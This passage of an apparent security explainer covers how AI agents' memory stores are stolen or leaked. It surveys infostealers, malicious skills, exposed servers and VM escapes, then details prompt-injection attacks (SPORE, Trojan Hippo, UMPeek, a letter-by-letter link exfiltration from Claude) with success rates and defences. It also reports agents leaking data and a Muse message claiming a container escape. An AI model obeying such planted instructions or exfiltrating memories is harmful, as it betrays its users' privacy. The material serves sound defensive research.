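| How the thief got the password | Potential victims or logins found | Share that matched the current Google password | Likelihood of a hijacking, compared with a random Google user |
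|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at another service | 1.9 billion | 7% | 10 times |
| Keylogger | 788,000 | 12% | About 40 times |
| Phishing | 12.4 million | 25% | 400 times |

Phishing victims were about 3.6 times as likely as breach victims to have their current password exposed, but 40 times as likely to have their account hijacked. The researchers attribute this to Google's login checks, which compare each attempt with the user's usual location and device. A list of leaked passwords does not help a thief pass those checks, but 83% of the phishing kits also recorded the victim's location, which the thief could imitate.

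These figures predate widespread concern about infostealers that copy session cookies, so the keylogger row probably understates the current danger from malware.

When an account requires a second factor, such as a code sent to the user's phone, a password alone is not enough to get in. Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues (2024), in *Sweeter than honey*, posted the passwords of 176 decoy Gmail accounts on a hacker forum in 2022 and watched each account for 60 days. Intruders fully entered only 12, because most did not complete the second check. In the study by Onaolapo and colleagues, which had Google's login checks turned off, intruders got into all 30 accounts leaked on forums.

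The two studies are not a controlled comparison. Stibbe and colleagues watched the accounts for less time and showed the passwords only to forum members who had replied to the post or paid for access. They also told readers that the accounts worked with any phone number, so the check may have deterred intruders rather than blocked them, and a determined thief might have continued.

Half of the posts also promised access to other services, such as PayPal and Netflix. Intruders tried those accounts more often and sooner, which suggests that they value a mailbox partly for the other accounts they can reach through it.

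Passkeys should work better against phishing. A passkey is a secret key, stored on the user's device or in a password manager, that signs login requests only for the genuine website. An attacker with a fake page therefore gets nothing reusable from a passkey, but can collect a texted code and use it immediately. The benefit is smaller if the account still accepts a password, and a passkey does not stop malware from copying the session cookie after the user logs in. There seems to be little independent field evidence on how much passkeys reduce account takeovers.

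### One stolen key, many mailboxes

Stronger logins also don't stop an intruder who can forge the proof that a login took place. Microsoft's login system issues this proof as a token signed with a secret key, and its mail service accepts tokens with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can make a token for any account it covers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, did this.

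Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. The key should not have opened business or government mailboxes, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens let the group use it to get into essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The group chose its targets carefully. From May 2023, it read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A second factor or a passkey would not have protected these users, because the group used forged tokens to skip the login.

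The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day they also received several alerts from a rule the department had built on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft, which had not detected the theft itself, provided that log only to customers on a more expensive plan. By the time of the alerts, the intruders had been reading some mailboxes for weeks. Microsoft invalidated the key later in June and soon saw the group trying to get back in by phishing, which suggested that the fix had worked.

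The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. When it finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

The Drift intruders had to steal existing tokens, but Storm-0558 could make new ones for whichever mailbox it wanted. A provider that signs login tokens for personal agents would need to protect a similar signing key. Anyone who stole it might be able to reach the agents' notes and connected accounts as well as mail.

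### Getting an account back

A user whose account is hijacked depends heavily on the provider to recover it. Bursztein and colleagues found that in February 2013, Google users recovered their accounts 81% of the time by text message to a registered phone and 75% of the time through a second email address. People with neither had to rely on methods such as security questions or a manual review, which succeeded only 14% of the time.

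A provider can also make some of the hijackers' tactics useless. In October 2011, hijackers who changed an account's password also deleted the owner's email in bulk 46% of the time. The researchers believe they did this to stop owners from warning their contacts. Google then let owners restore whatever the hijacker had deleted, and by November 2012 the share had fallen to 1.6%.

Other changes are harder for the owner to spot. In the 2012 sample, hijackers had set up forwarding rules in 15% of accounts and a different reply address in 26%. These settings can send contacts' replies to the hijacker even after the owner changes the password, so the researchers recommend that the provider clear them or ask the owner to review them.

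An intruder could similarly add a standing instruction or a false note about a friend's new address to an agent's memory. Either would be harder to find than a forwarding rule, because the software writes most memory entries without being asked and the user may not know what should be there.

### What an agent adds

An intruder in a mailbox has to search for signs of money and work out which contacts might be useful, but an agent's notes and contact map may already record both.

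Notes stolen from an AI agent could make phishing and scams more effective. The hijackers in Ho and colleagues' study rarely personalised their messages, probably because it took too much effort when they were writing to hundreds of people. A thief with an agent's notes and a language model could do it with almost no effort. At the median rate of one newly hijacked account per 542 people, a thief who wrote to 200 contacts would usually gain none. At the best hijacker's rate of one in 26, the thief would gain about eight. Nobody has shown that personalised messages would reach that rate, and the study measured attacks on colleagues rather than friends.

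The agent can also carry on the conversation. Bursztein and colleagues note that the loan scam needs at least two rounds of email and can take a day or two, so the account's owner may notice before it is finished. An agent could answer a worried sister within seconds, from the user's real address and in the user's usual style. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email, which should help if an outsider has tricked the agent, because the real user sees the request. It may not help if the thief has logged in as the user and can approve the message.

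Providers may also find the intrusion harder to detect. Bursztein and colleagues suggest watching for accounts that suddenly show hijacker-like behavior, such as searching old mail for bank details. A personal agent might run the same search while preparing its user's tax return. Ho and colleagues' detector relied partly on the number of recipients, which would not reveal an agent that wrote only to the three people most likely to pay.

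Recovery is more complicated when an agent is connected to the mailbox, because the thief can use the mailbox to reset the agent's password and the agent to read reset links sent to the mailbox. A user who changes only the mailbox password may leave the agent connected and under the thief's control. It is safer to get back into the mailbox with a phone or another method that the agent cannot reach, disconnect the agent in the mailbox's settings, and only then reset the agent's password.

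## How attackers steal the store itself

Malware on an OpenClaw user's computer can copy the agent's memory files without the working login that a thief would need to get into a mailbox. A cloud agent's files are harder to reach, because the thief needs either the user's login session or a way into the provider's machines. None of these attacks requires tricking the agent with hidden instructions.

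### Malware that took an agent's whole folder

In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had copied an OpenClaw user's files. It was the first live attack of this kind that researchers claimed to have documented, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*. Hudson Rock saw the stolen files, and the last column of the table gives its view of what a thief could do with them.

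| Stolen file | Contents | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | The user's email address, the location of the agent's workspace, and a token for the gateway, the program that connects the agent to the user's apps | Connect to the agent from elsewhere if the gateway is open to the internet, or pose as one of the user's apps |
| device.json | The device's signing keys, including the private one | Sign messages as the user's device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or linked cloud services |
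| soul.md | Instructions for how the agent should behave | Learn how freely the agent acts |
| AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | The agent's memory files | Read what the agent had noted about the user |

Hudson Rock quotes an instruction in soul.md for the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. It infers from this that the memory files "likely" contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, but it quotes nothing from those files. The warning that a thief could take over the victim's whole digital identity comes from a risk assessment by Hudson Rock's AI system. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used the stolen files.

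Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a version of Vidar, a ready-made infostealer active since 2018. It had no module for OpenClaw, but it took the agent's folder in a general search for file types and folder names that often contain secrets. Hudson Rock calls the theft inadvertent, although it also gives ".openclaw" as an example of the folder names the malware looked for. If someone had added that name to the search list, the theft was not entirely accidental, but it still took almost no work.

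Such thefts are probably more common than this one case suggests. An infostealer that copies files this way would take the same folder from any infected computer with OpenClaw on it, and the owner would have little reason to notice. Nobody seems to have counted how many collections of stolen files include an agent's notes.

### Infostealers that look for AI accounts

Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write modules to decrypt and read agents' files, as they already do for Chrome and Telegram. Eight months later, the prediction had partly come true. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes the security firm Symantec's analysis of an infostealer called Aoki. Earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest version also takes cookies for ChatGPT and Claude, settings files from the coding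 assistants Claude Code and Codex, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and others.

*Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026), published a week after Symantec's report, covers a similar discovery by the security firm Check Point. Check Point calls the infostealer Aokigahara, and its name and targets are so similar to those of the program in Symantec's report that the two may be the same. Bee Stealer has some of the same targets.

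These programs mainly steal logins, and no published target list names OpenClaw's memory files. According to Symantec, this is because a thief can turn a stolen AI key directly into money, by reselling it or running up usage on the victim's account. Arntz (2026) reports in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* that Anthropic has warned about thieves who do this with stolen session cookies.

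A stolen cookie that opens a ChatGPT or Claude account also gives access to its chats and saved memories. A thief who wanted only free usage could still read them, or sell the cookie to someone who would. There is no public report of a thief doing either, and it would be hard to detect from the outside.

The lack of a dedicated module for OpenClaw's notes is not very reassuring, because thieves can read the notes without one. Chrome encrypts passwords, so criminals need special code to extract them. OpenClaw's notes are plain text, and a thief can give them to a language model as they are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the software also stores secrets unencrypted.

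### Malicious add-ons

Attackers can also get malware onto a computer by hiding it in an add-on for the agent. OpenClaw users extend their agents with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish on the site ClawHub. In February, OpenClaw's developers announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check the skills. The Hacker News reported in the same month that attackers were already getting around the scans by keeping the malware on imitation OpenClaw websites and using the skill only to send people there. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two infostealers for Macs.

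Avoiding unknown skills doesn't protect a user if an attacker takes over an established one. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes an attack on MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. The attackers exploited the company's automated release system to get its publishing tokens, then released infected versions of two genuine packages, one of them a memory plugin for OpenClaw.

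The malware in the plugin started whenever the agent's gateway started or the agent recalled a memory. The plugin then passed it the user's prompt and details of the computer. ClawBeat lists only credentials among the stolen data, including Amazon cloud keys and tokens for code-hosting sites, so it is unclear whether the attackers also received the prompts. The malware could easily have copied the agent's memories too.

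### OpenClaw servers open to the internet

An attacker may not need malware if the owner has left the agent reachable from the internet. This can happen when someone runs OpenClaw on a rented server or opens the gateway to reach it while away from home. The Hacker News reported in February that researchers at the security company SecurityScorecard had found "hundreds of thousands" of exposed OpenClaw installations.

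Researchers usually get such counts by sending requests to huge numbers of internet addresses and tallying the replies that look like the software. A reply shows that the gateway is reachable, but not that a stranger can read the notes behind it. If the gateway requires a token, an attacker still has to get one, as the infostealer did in the case Hudson Rock reported. A scan can also count abandoned installations, decoys set up by researchers, and the same computer twice if it has two addresses.

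SecurityScorecard was mainly worried about flaws that allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a computer just by sending it a request. On an OpenClaw machine with such a flaw, the attacker could read the notes and keys and use any account the agent could use. The number of vulnerable installations changes as owners install updates and new flaws appear. There seems to be no public count of stores stolen this way.

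Owners can avoid most of this risk by making the gateway accept connections only from the computer it runs on. To reach the agent from a phone, they can use a virtual private network, which takes some setup but hides the gateway from scanners.

### Breaking out of a virtual machine

Muse users don't have to secure a server, because Meta runs one for them. One physical computer, the host, normally runs many users' virtual machines. A program on the host called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own share of memory and disk space, and programs inside the virtual machine cannot access memory or disk space outside that share. The hypervisor also handles their requests to use the disk or the network.

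A bug in how the hypervisor handles a request can let a program inside a virtual machine run code on the host, which is called a virtual machine escape. From the host, the attacker may be able to read the memory and disks of the other virtual machines, or use the host's connections to reach the company's internal systems.

Meta uses KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux operating system. An internal post that Koebler saw describes "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" shortly before Muse's launch. Several of the flaws were in Linux itself, and at least one was related to an exploit found in July. A flaw that someone discovers in Linux, perhaps while working on a different product, can therefore put Muse users at risk until Meta installs a fix.

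Meta's engineers began an urgent security push on 27 August, twelve days before the launch. According to the post, it lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work probably continued after people started using Muse. They also reduced the number of internal systems the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses the hosts could contact. These limits should contain some of the damage if another escape succeeds.

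One Meta employee, who spoke to Koebler anonymously, called the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta says it is proud of its work on Muse's security, and Koebler notes that a rush like this is not unusual before a major launch. The flaws were serious, but Koebler does not report that any attacker used them.

The amounts Meta pays outside researchers for reporting flaws suggest how it ranks the dangers. It offers $300,000, the highest sum on its bounty site, for an escape from Muse's virtual machine, and it calls a breach of that boundary "a first-class security risk". Meta's *Payout guidelines*, which cover its products more generally, offer up to $130,000 for taking over an account and up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling".

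For a researcher who has found an escape but no way to go further, Meta's bounty probably pays more than selling the stolen stores would, even without considering the law. One escape opens only one host. If that host runs 100 virtual machines, their stores would bring in just $200 at the average of $2 each from the earlier invented example. All ten million stores in that example would bring in $20 million, 67 times the bounty, but to reach them the attacker would have to repeat the escape on thousands of hosts or get from one host into the systems that manage them all. Either would give Meta more chances to notice.

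### Messages that may belong to other users

A provider can also expose data without any attack. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about Muse's behavior. Some had received messages about childcare requests, career advice or product orders that had nothing to do with them. One employee mostly used Muse for weather and tide information for fishing. In early November, Muse added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab, although he said he had never discussed banking with it or shared an account.

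Meta said that the model had hallucinated many of these messages and that the company had already dealt with the problem. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to somebody else. A language model can invent an exact amount as easily as a round one, so the precision of the balances doesn't show that they were real. Only Meta could check its records to see whether any user had those balances.

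If the balances were real, the virtual machines may still have worked as intended. Muse sends some data out of each user's machine to run the model, so one possible explanation is that a mistake in the systems that handle many users' requests sent a reply to the wrong person. Meta told TechCrunch that employees use different versions of Muse from the public (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*), so a bug in the employees' version may never have affected the public.

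Another exposure is better documented. In October, researchers accessed 6,800 shared Muse conversations, some of which included internal company documents. Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Users had chosen to share these chats, but many presumably meant them only for a friend or colleague. It is not known whether anyone besides the researchers collected them.

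### What a stolen session can export

An attacker who has taken over a user's Muse session can try asking for the files. In September, Peter James got his 6.8-gigabyte archive by asking for it. He told Meta he was concerned that sensitive files could leave the machine through an ordinary conversation and a connected storage account.

Meta did not consider this a flaw. *Meta's Muse Sent a Researcher Its Entire Filesystem* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that draws on reporting by The Verge, gives the fullest account of Meta's reply. A Meta spokesperson compared Muse to a laptop, whose owner can see its files, and said the export gave nobody "privileged access to Meta infrastructure or to other people's data". Nat Friedman, who works on AI at Meta, called it "intended behaviour", and the bounty programme marked James's report "Not Applicable".

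Meta has a good case regarding the owner's access. People should be able to see and copy what an agent has recorded about them, and James did not show that he could reach anyone else's data. One of Muse's messages included a claim that it had escaped its container, but James found no proof of this.

To copy a laptop's files, a thief has to hold the laptop or keep malware running on it until the copying is done. With a cloud agent, malware has to run only long enough to steal the session, and the thief can then do the copying from anywhere. Patrick Wardle's attack on the Mac app captured a token that controlled the agent, though Meta has since fixed the flaw. A thief with a token like that could presumably have made the same request as James.

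Such a thief could probably get the same notes and logs as James, including the guidance that Muse writes for itself each night. The archive should not contain the real account passwords and tokens if Meta's internal barrier works as described. Until somebody ended the session, the thief could still tell the agent to use the connected accounts, except for actions that need a separate approval the thief can't give.

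The archive may also contain messages from apps that the user never connected. One Meta employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, a messaging app whose end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Paul describes how Reuters reproduced this with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications on an Android phone, and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. The tests did not show how much of the text Muse saved, but Signal would not protect any text it did save.

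Muse does not reliably refuse to export its files. Hermes reports that a second developer, Jonny L. Saunders, repeated James's export and called it "extremely easy", but The Verge's Muse at first refused a similar request as a security risk.

A full export might at least be noticeable. James's archive was about 2.7 gigabytes compressed and would take around three and a half minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Meta could delay an export of that size or ask the user to log in again first, with little inconvenience to people who rarely export their data. The notes alone are probably a tiny fraction of the archive, and a thief could read them in the chat window. This would be much harder to distinguish from normal use, because Muse reads its own notes all the time.

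### How the routes compare

The ratings for effort and detection below are rough judgements, because nobody has measured either.

| Route | Effort | Victims per success | Chance of detection | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infostealer on the device | Low, using ready-made malware | One device, though a campaign can infect thousands | Low | One documented theft of an agent's memory files |
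| Malicious add-on | Low for a new skill, higher for taking over an established package | Everyone who installs it | High in time, since researchers can inspect public packages | Malware that steals credentials, but no confirmed theft of memories |
| Exposed OpenClaw server | Low if the owner has not fixed a known flaw | One server, though scans can find many | Low unless the owner checks the logs | Exposure, but no confirmed theft |
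| Stolen session for a cloud assistant | Low once malware has copied the cookie or token | One user | Moderate, because the provider can look for unusual logins | Thieves have used Claude accounts, but there is no confirmed theft of memories |
| Virtual machine escape | Very high | Everyone on the same host, and possibly more | Moderate, and higher if the attacker repeats it | Flaws that Meta fixed, but no known theft |
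| Provider sends data to the wrong user | None, but nobody can choose the victim | Unpredictable | High, because the recipient sees it | Disputed reports from Meta employees |

Criminals already use infostealers to take bank logins and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers, and they can take the agent's folder too at almost no extra cost. Infecting computers only for the memory stores would be expensive. An infected computer cost 10 to 18 cents in Herley's figures from the early 2010s. If one computer in 100 has a personal agent installed, each memory store would cost the thief $10 to $18, several times the $2 it was worth in the invented example.

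As long as people keep memory stores in local files, most thefts will probably come from ordinary infostealer infections. Moving to a cloud agent takes the notes off the laptop but leaves a session there that can open them, so the user still has to keep malware off the device. The user also has to rely on the provider to keep customers' data separate. Local files may be safer for someone who keeps their computer secure, but someone who seldom installs updates is probably better off with a company running the server.

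## How an agent can be made to reveal what it remembers

An attacker who cannot reach the files in a memory store may still be able to reach the agent, which has permission to read them. Passwords, encryption and separate virtual machines keep out people and programs without that permission. But they do little if the agent looks up a fact and passes it to the wrong person, because the database receives a normal request from an authorised program.

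Outsiders can use prompt injection to make an agent reveal what it remembers. The attack works because the user's request, the retrieved memories and any web page the agent opens all arrive in the same input, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Computer scientists have long called a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider gets it to use its owner's authority for the outsider's purposes.

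### The three conditions

Data can leak this way only if three conditions hold at once:

- The agent can read private memory.
- It reads text that an outsider controls.
- It has some way to send data out.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination by its common name, the "lethal trifecta". Even the agent that declined a meeting because of a hospital scan met all three conditions, and information could leave through its reply to the colleague. An agent can also leak information by opening a web page. The site's owner can see the address the agent requested, so an address that contains a fact reveals that fact to the owner. Removing any one condition stops the attack, but many tasks people want from a personal agent need all three.

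### Questioning an agent that many people share

Some agents use one memory to serve many people. A hospital's assistant, for example, might save the questions doctors ask and use them to answer similar ones later. An attacker with an ordinary account can name a topic, such as diabetes, so that the software retrieves other users' saved questions about it, and then ask the agent to repeat them. MEXTRA, an attack from 2025, works this way and requires only the ability to send questions and read the answers.

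*ADAM*, published in April 2026, uses the agent's answers so far to estimate what the memory contains. It then picks the next question with the help of entropy, a measure of how uncertain that estimate still is.

Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* compares ADAM and MEXTRA on an agent that works with health records. ADAM scores between 76 and 82 with four models, and MEXTRA between 45 and 55. On a more general agent, Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)* gives ADAM 70 to 81 and MEXTRA 36 to 40. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores because the site's labels are unreliable. For instance, one column is labelled "extraction error", although the best attacks score highest in it.

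The main defence is to give each user a separate memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues explain in *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory company Mem0 all do this, so a stranger's questions can bring up only the stranger's own records. This attack is therefore a much greater threat to agents shared by a workplace or family than to Muse or Dots.

### A tool that collects memories

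Keeping memories separate does not help if the agent itself passes them on. Agents often include remembered details when they call an outside tool, such as giving a clinic's booking service the reason for an appointment. Gao and colleagues built an attack called SPORE, in which the developer of a malicious tool exploits this behavior. The developer cannot see the model, its instructions or the memory database, but can change the tool's replies after people have installed it.

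The tool's first reply contains an instruction to send retrieved memories back to the tool, and that instruction stays in the conversation. Later replies contain only topics, which the attacker chooses to make the agent retrieve memories the tool has not yet received. Agent platforms usually allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the tool's last reply leaves an instruction to resume later.

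The researchers filled a test agent's memory with 200 records of medical conversations and measured what share of them reached the tool:

| How often the user triggers the tool | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 80% | 75.5% | 69% |
| 20 times, continuing the conversation after each | 47% | 42% | 30% |
| Once, continuing the conversation | 14% | 9.5% | 6% |
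| Once, after which the instruction stays in long-term memory while the user asks 200 routine questions | 76.5% | 77.5% | 75% |

MEXTRA, which the researchers adapted to work through a tool, got only 3% of the records from GPT-5-mini with 200 triggers. The last row of the table is the most worrying because the user has to trigger the tool only once. However, the 200 questions were related in subject to the planted instruction, which helped the software retrieve that instruction. When the questions were less closely related, the attack got 42%.

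The user might also notice that something was wrong, because in the 200-trigger test with GPT-5-mini the agent answered only 61.5% of requests properly. With Gemini (last row), it answered 98% properly.

The researchers then tried SPORE on agents they set up on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. SPORE extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. If the tool requires users to log in through OAuth, its developer can also see whose memories they are.

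Two defences reduced the leaks but did not stop them. In the 200-trigger test, telling the agent never to transmit private data cut the share from 80% to 32.5%. Having a second model screen the tool's replies for hidden instructions cut it to 54%.

### An instruction that waits for a sensitive topic

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das et al., 2026) tested an attack that starts with a single email. When the agent reads the email, an instruction hidden in it ends up in the agent's memory. The instruction has no effect until the user brings up a subject the attacker has chosen, perhaps weeks later. The agent then emails the attacker what the user has just written. If the subject is health, a question about preparing for Thursday's scan could trigger the attack. The attack uses memory to hide the instruction, and the information it steals is new rather than remembered.

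The researchers built a simulated email assistant and gave it four types of memory in turn. They assumed that the attacker knows how the assistant and its memory work but cannot see inside the model. A program wrote many versions of the attacker's email, tried them on a copy of the assistant and kept improving the best ones. The researchers then tested the best emails on new cases covering finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. An attack counted as successful if the user's private information reached the attacker after 100 harmless sessions.

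| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations, kept in full | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Facts that a second model extracts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| A list of saved entries | 85% | 15% | 5% |

Each figure appears to rest on about 20 cases, so a five-point difference is a single case. Success rates also varied widely from one run to the next when the researchers shuffled the order of the harmless sessions for two of the memory types.

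The memory-system defences that worked well also took away useful abilities. With Gemini, saving only what the user typed cut the attack success rate to between 5% and 10%, but the agent then largely forgot its own advice. With searchable conversations, its score for recalling earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%. Saving nothing from sessions in which the agent opened the inbox cut the success rate to 5% or less, but the agent could no longer learn anything from email. Limiting entries to 80 characters did not protect the list of saved entries, where 85% of attacks still worked. A rule that blocked sending after any contact with untrusted text stopped every attack, but also stopped the agent from reading an email and answering it.

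A planted instruction is dangerous partly because, as Piet and colleagues point out, software usually inserts memories into the system prompt, the standing instructions that models are trained to give the most weight. Filters that check incoming emails and web pages don't check it there. Cisco reported a similar weakness in the coding agent Claude Code, where altered memory files made the agent recommend insecure practices as if they were good ones. Anthropic then removed users' memories from the system prompt.

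Anthropic has told Claude not to save commands word for word, according to *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The post reports that lasting instructions were harder to plant in models that reason before they answer. In one test, Claude noticed the attack, but the attack still succeeded.

### Working out the profile from the agent's choices

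An outsider may be able to learn what an agent remembers without asking about it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider an outsider the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a travel company. This person can make only ordinary requests and see only the agent's answers and actions.

The UMPeek method infers what an agent remembers about a user from choices that a request left open. Suppose an outsider asks the agent to suggest a restaurant, says nothing about diet, and gets only vegetarian places. This suggests that the user is vegetarian, but it could be a coincidence. The outsider repeats the request and then asks for something different, such as catering for a meeting. The outsider becomes more confident in the guess if the agent chooses vegetarian food again, and drops the guess if the agent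 orders steak.

The researchers score the guesses with F1, which combines precision (the share of guesses that are right) and recall (the share of the target facts that the attacker finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across four sets of test tasks and three memory systems, all using the model Qwen3-14B, UMPeek scored 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests. The best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. ADAM scored 0.002, because the outsider could not reach any stored text for ADAM to extract.

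UMPeek also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. The researchers gave each service invented chat histories and picked 20 facts that they had confirmed it kept. With at most three requests per fact, UMPeek found about half of the facts on average, and about half of its guesses were wrong. The examples are mild, such as an agent revealing an interest in travel photography by suggesting camera-friendly places in Iceland.

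In a separate test of OpenClaw, the agent revealed the chosen preference in its first answer in all 25 cases. The researchers had selected those cases, so the result does not show how much OpenClaw reveals in general.

This leak is hard to stop because the choices that reveal personal information also make the agent useful. An agent that keeps declining meetings on Thursday mornings is doing its job, but a persistent colleague may begin to suspect that the user is having a course of medical treatment. The researchers tried two filters that check each answer separately. After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much with one filter, and 90% as much with the other, as it did with no defence. A third defence withheld some of the choices that personal information had changed. It reduced the average score to 0.187 but made the agent worse at personalised tasks.

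### What left a Claude account in July 2026

In *The Memory Heist*, Ayush Paul (2026) showed how a web page could extract personal details from Anthropic's ordinary Claude chatbot. Every new conversation includes Claude's summary of the user's past chats, and Claude can also open web pages.

Anthropic had foreseen the obvious attack, in which a page tells Claude to put private data in a web address and visit it. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. Paul exploited the permission to follow links. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of letters. Claude could spell out a word by clicking, and the server's log recorded every click.

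The attack still had to give Claude a reason to do this. Simple instructions worked unreliably, and Claude found several cover stories suspicious. The cover story that worked was a coffee shop's website with a fake security check that asked AI assistants to identify their user. As Willison notes, the site showed this check only to Claude, so a person opening the same link would not have seen it.

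The server received Paul's full name, his employer and his home town. Nothing in the conversation showed that Claude had sent anything. The method is slow because each letter takes another page request. Copying a 1,000-character summary would take about 1,000 requests, but a home town is short and can be the answer to a bank's security question.

According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a bounty. It has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches, which closes this route but also makes Claude less able to browse a website. Paul attacked his own account and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked on other people.

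Researchers had already found another way to get the same data. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that opened a Claude chat with hidden instructions already in the message box. An attacker could advertise the link on Google under a genuine claude.com address. If the user pressed send, Claude could summarise past conversations and upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. TechNadu's *The Claudy Day Vulnerability Chains Prompt Injection, Open Redirects, and Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw and was still working on the rest.

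### An audit of five products

The *FORGETMENOT* audit gives the broadest view of what commercial assistants reveal. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, such as a home address or an illness, and chose unusual details that a model could not easily guess. They mentioned these details in ordinary chats, then tried to retrieve them with direct questions and with tricks such as claiming an emergency.

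The table shows results for chats in which the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. The first three columns cover accounts whose chat history the researchers had deleted but whose saved memory they had kept. The last column averages results after they had deleted both and waited 48 hours, and it includes some additional tests.

| Product | Attributes stored | Direct questions that revealed the fact | Trick prompts that revealed it | Prompts that revealed it after full deletion |
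|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 59% | about 26% | about 24% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 2.1% |

The researchers were logged in to the account when they measured these rates, which they call leakage rates. Users would expect an assistant to tell them where they live, so the rates are more useful as a guide to what a thief with a stolen session could get by asking. The thief would do best to start with plain questions, though tricks sometimes revealed facts that questions did not. Copilot, for example, responded that it had no date of birth on record, then disclosed one after a trick prompt.

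Outside text also affected what the assistants saved. When the researchers pasted a document containing phrases such as "remember this", the share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude saved no identifiers, such as phone numbers, from ordinary chats, but it saved half of those in pasted text.

Only one test involved sending data to somebody else. It used Gemini, which could write and send emails by itself. The other four assistants did not do this in the researchers' trials. In 31.9% of attempts, Gemini's email contained a stored fact that had not been mentioned in that conversation. Of the 83 attributes tested, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. The researchers entered the prompts themselves and assumed that an attacker could get similar text to a user, so the 31.9% figure does not account for how difficult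 that would be.

The audit covers only two invented people, and the companies may have changed their products since. The researchers also used fairly simple tricks, so a more skilled attacker might extract more information.

### How far laboratory rates predict real attacks

The high success rates above apply only once the user has installed the malicious tool, or the agent has read the email and kept its instruction. Some tests also make the last step easy. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* describes a copy of Paul's attack that stole an access key, but Tencent had put the key in the agent's memory and told the agent to follow any instructions on web pages.

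The invented memories are also unusually valuable to an attacker. SPORE's target held 200 medical conversations, and the two people in the audit had secrets in every category. Credentials and medical records were rare in the real ChatGPT memories that Garimella studied, so a typical theft would yield less valuable material. But real memory lists can be short. One use of the malicious tool extracted 28 of 200 records (14%) from GPT-5-mini, more than the average user in Garimella's study had in total. A percentage measured on a large test store may therefore understate how quickly an attacker could empty a small one.

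Repeated attempts greatly improve an attacker's chances. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI attackers against agents without memory in 21 scenarios, and the attackers succeeded on the first attempt only 0 to 1% of the time. A real attacker may get only one email past a user's spam filter, but can first practise on a copy of the agent, as in the Trojan Hippo experiment, without the victim seeing the failures.

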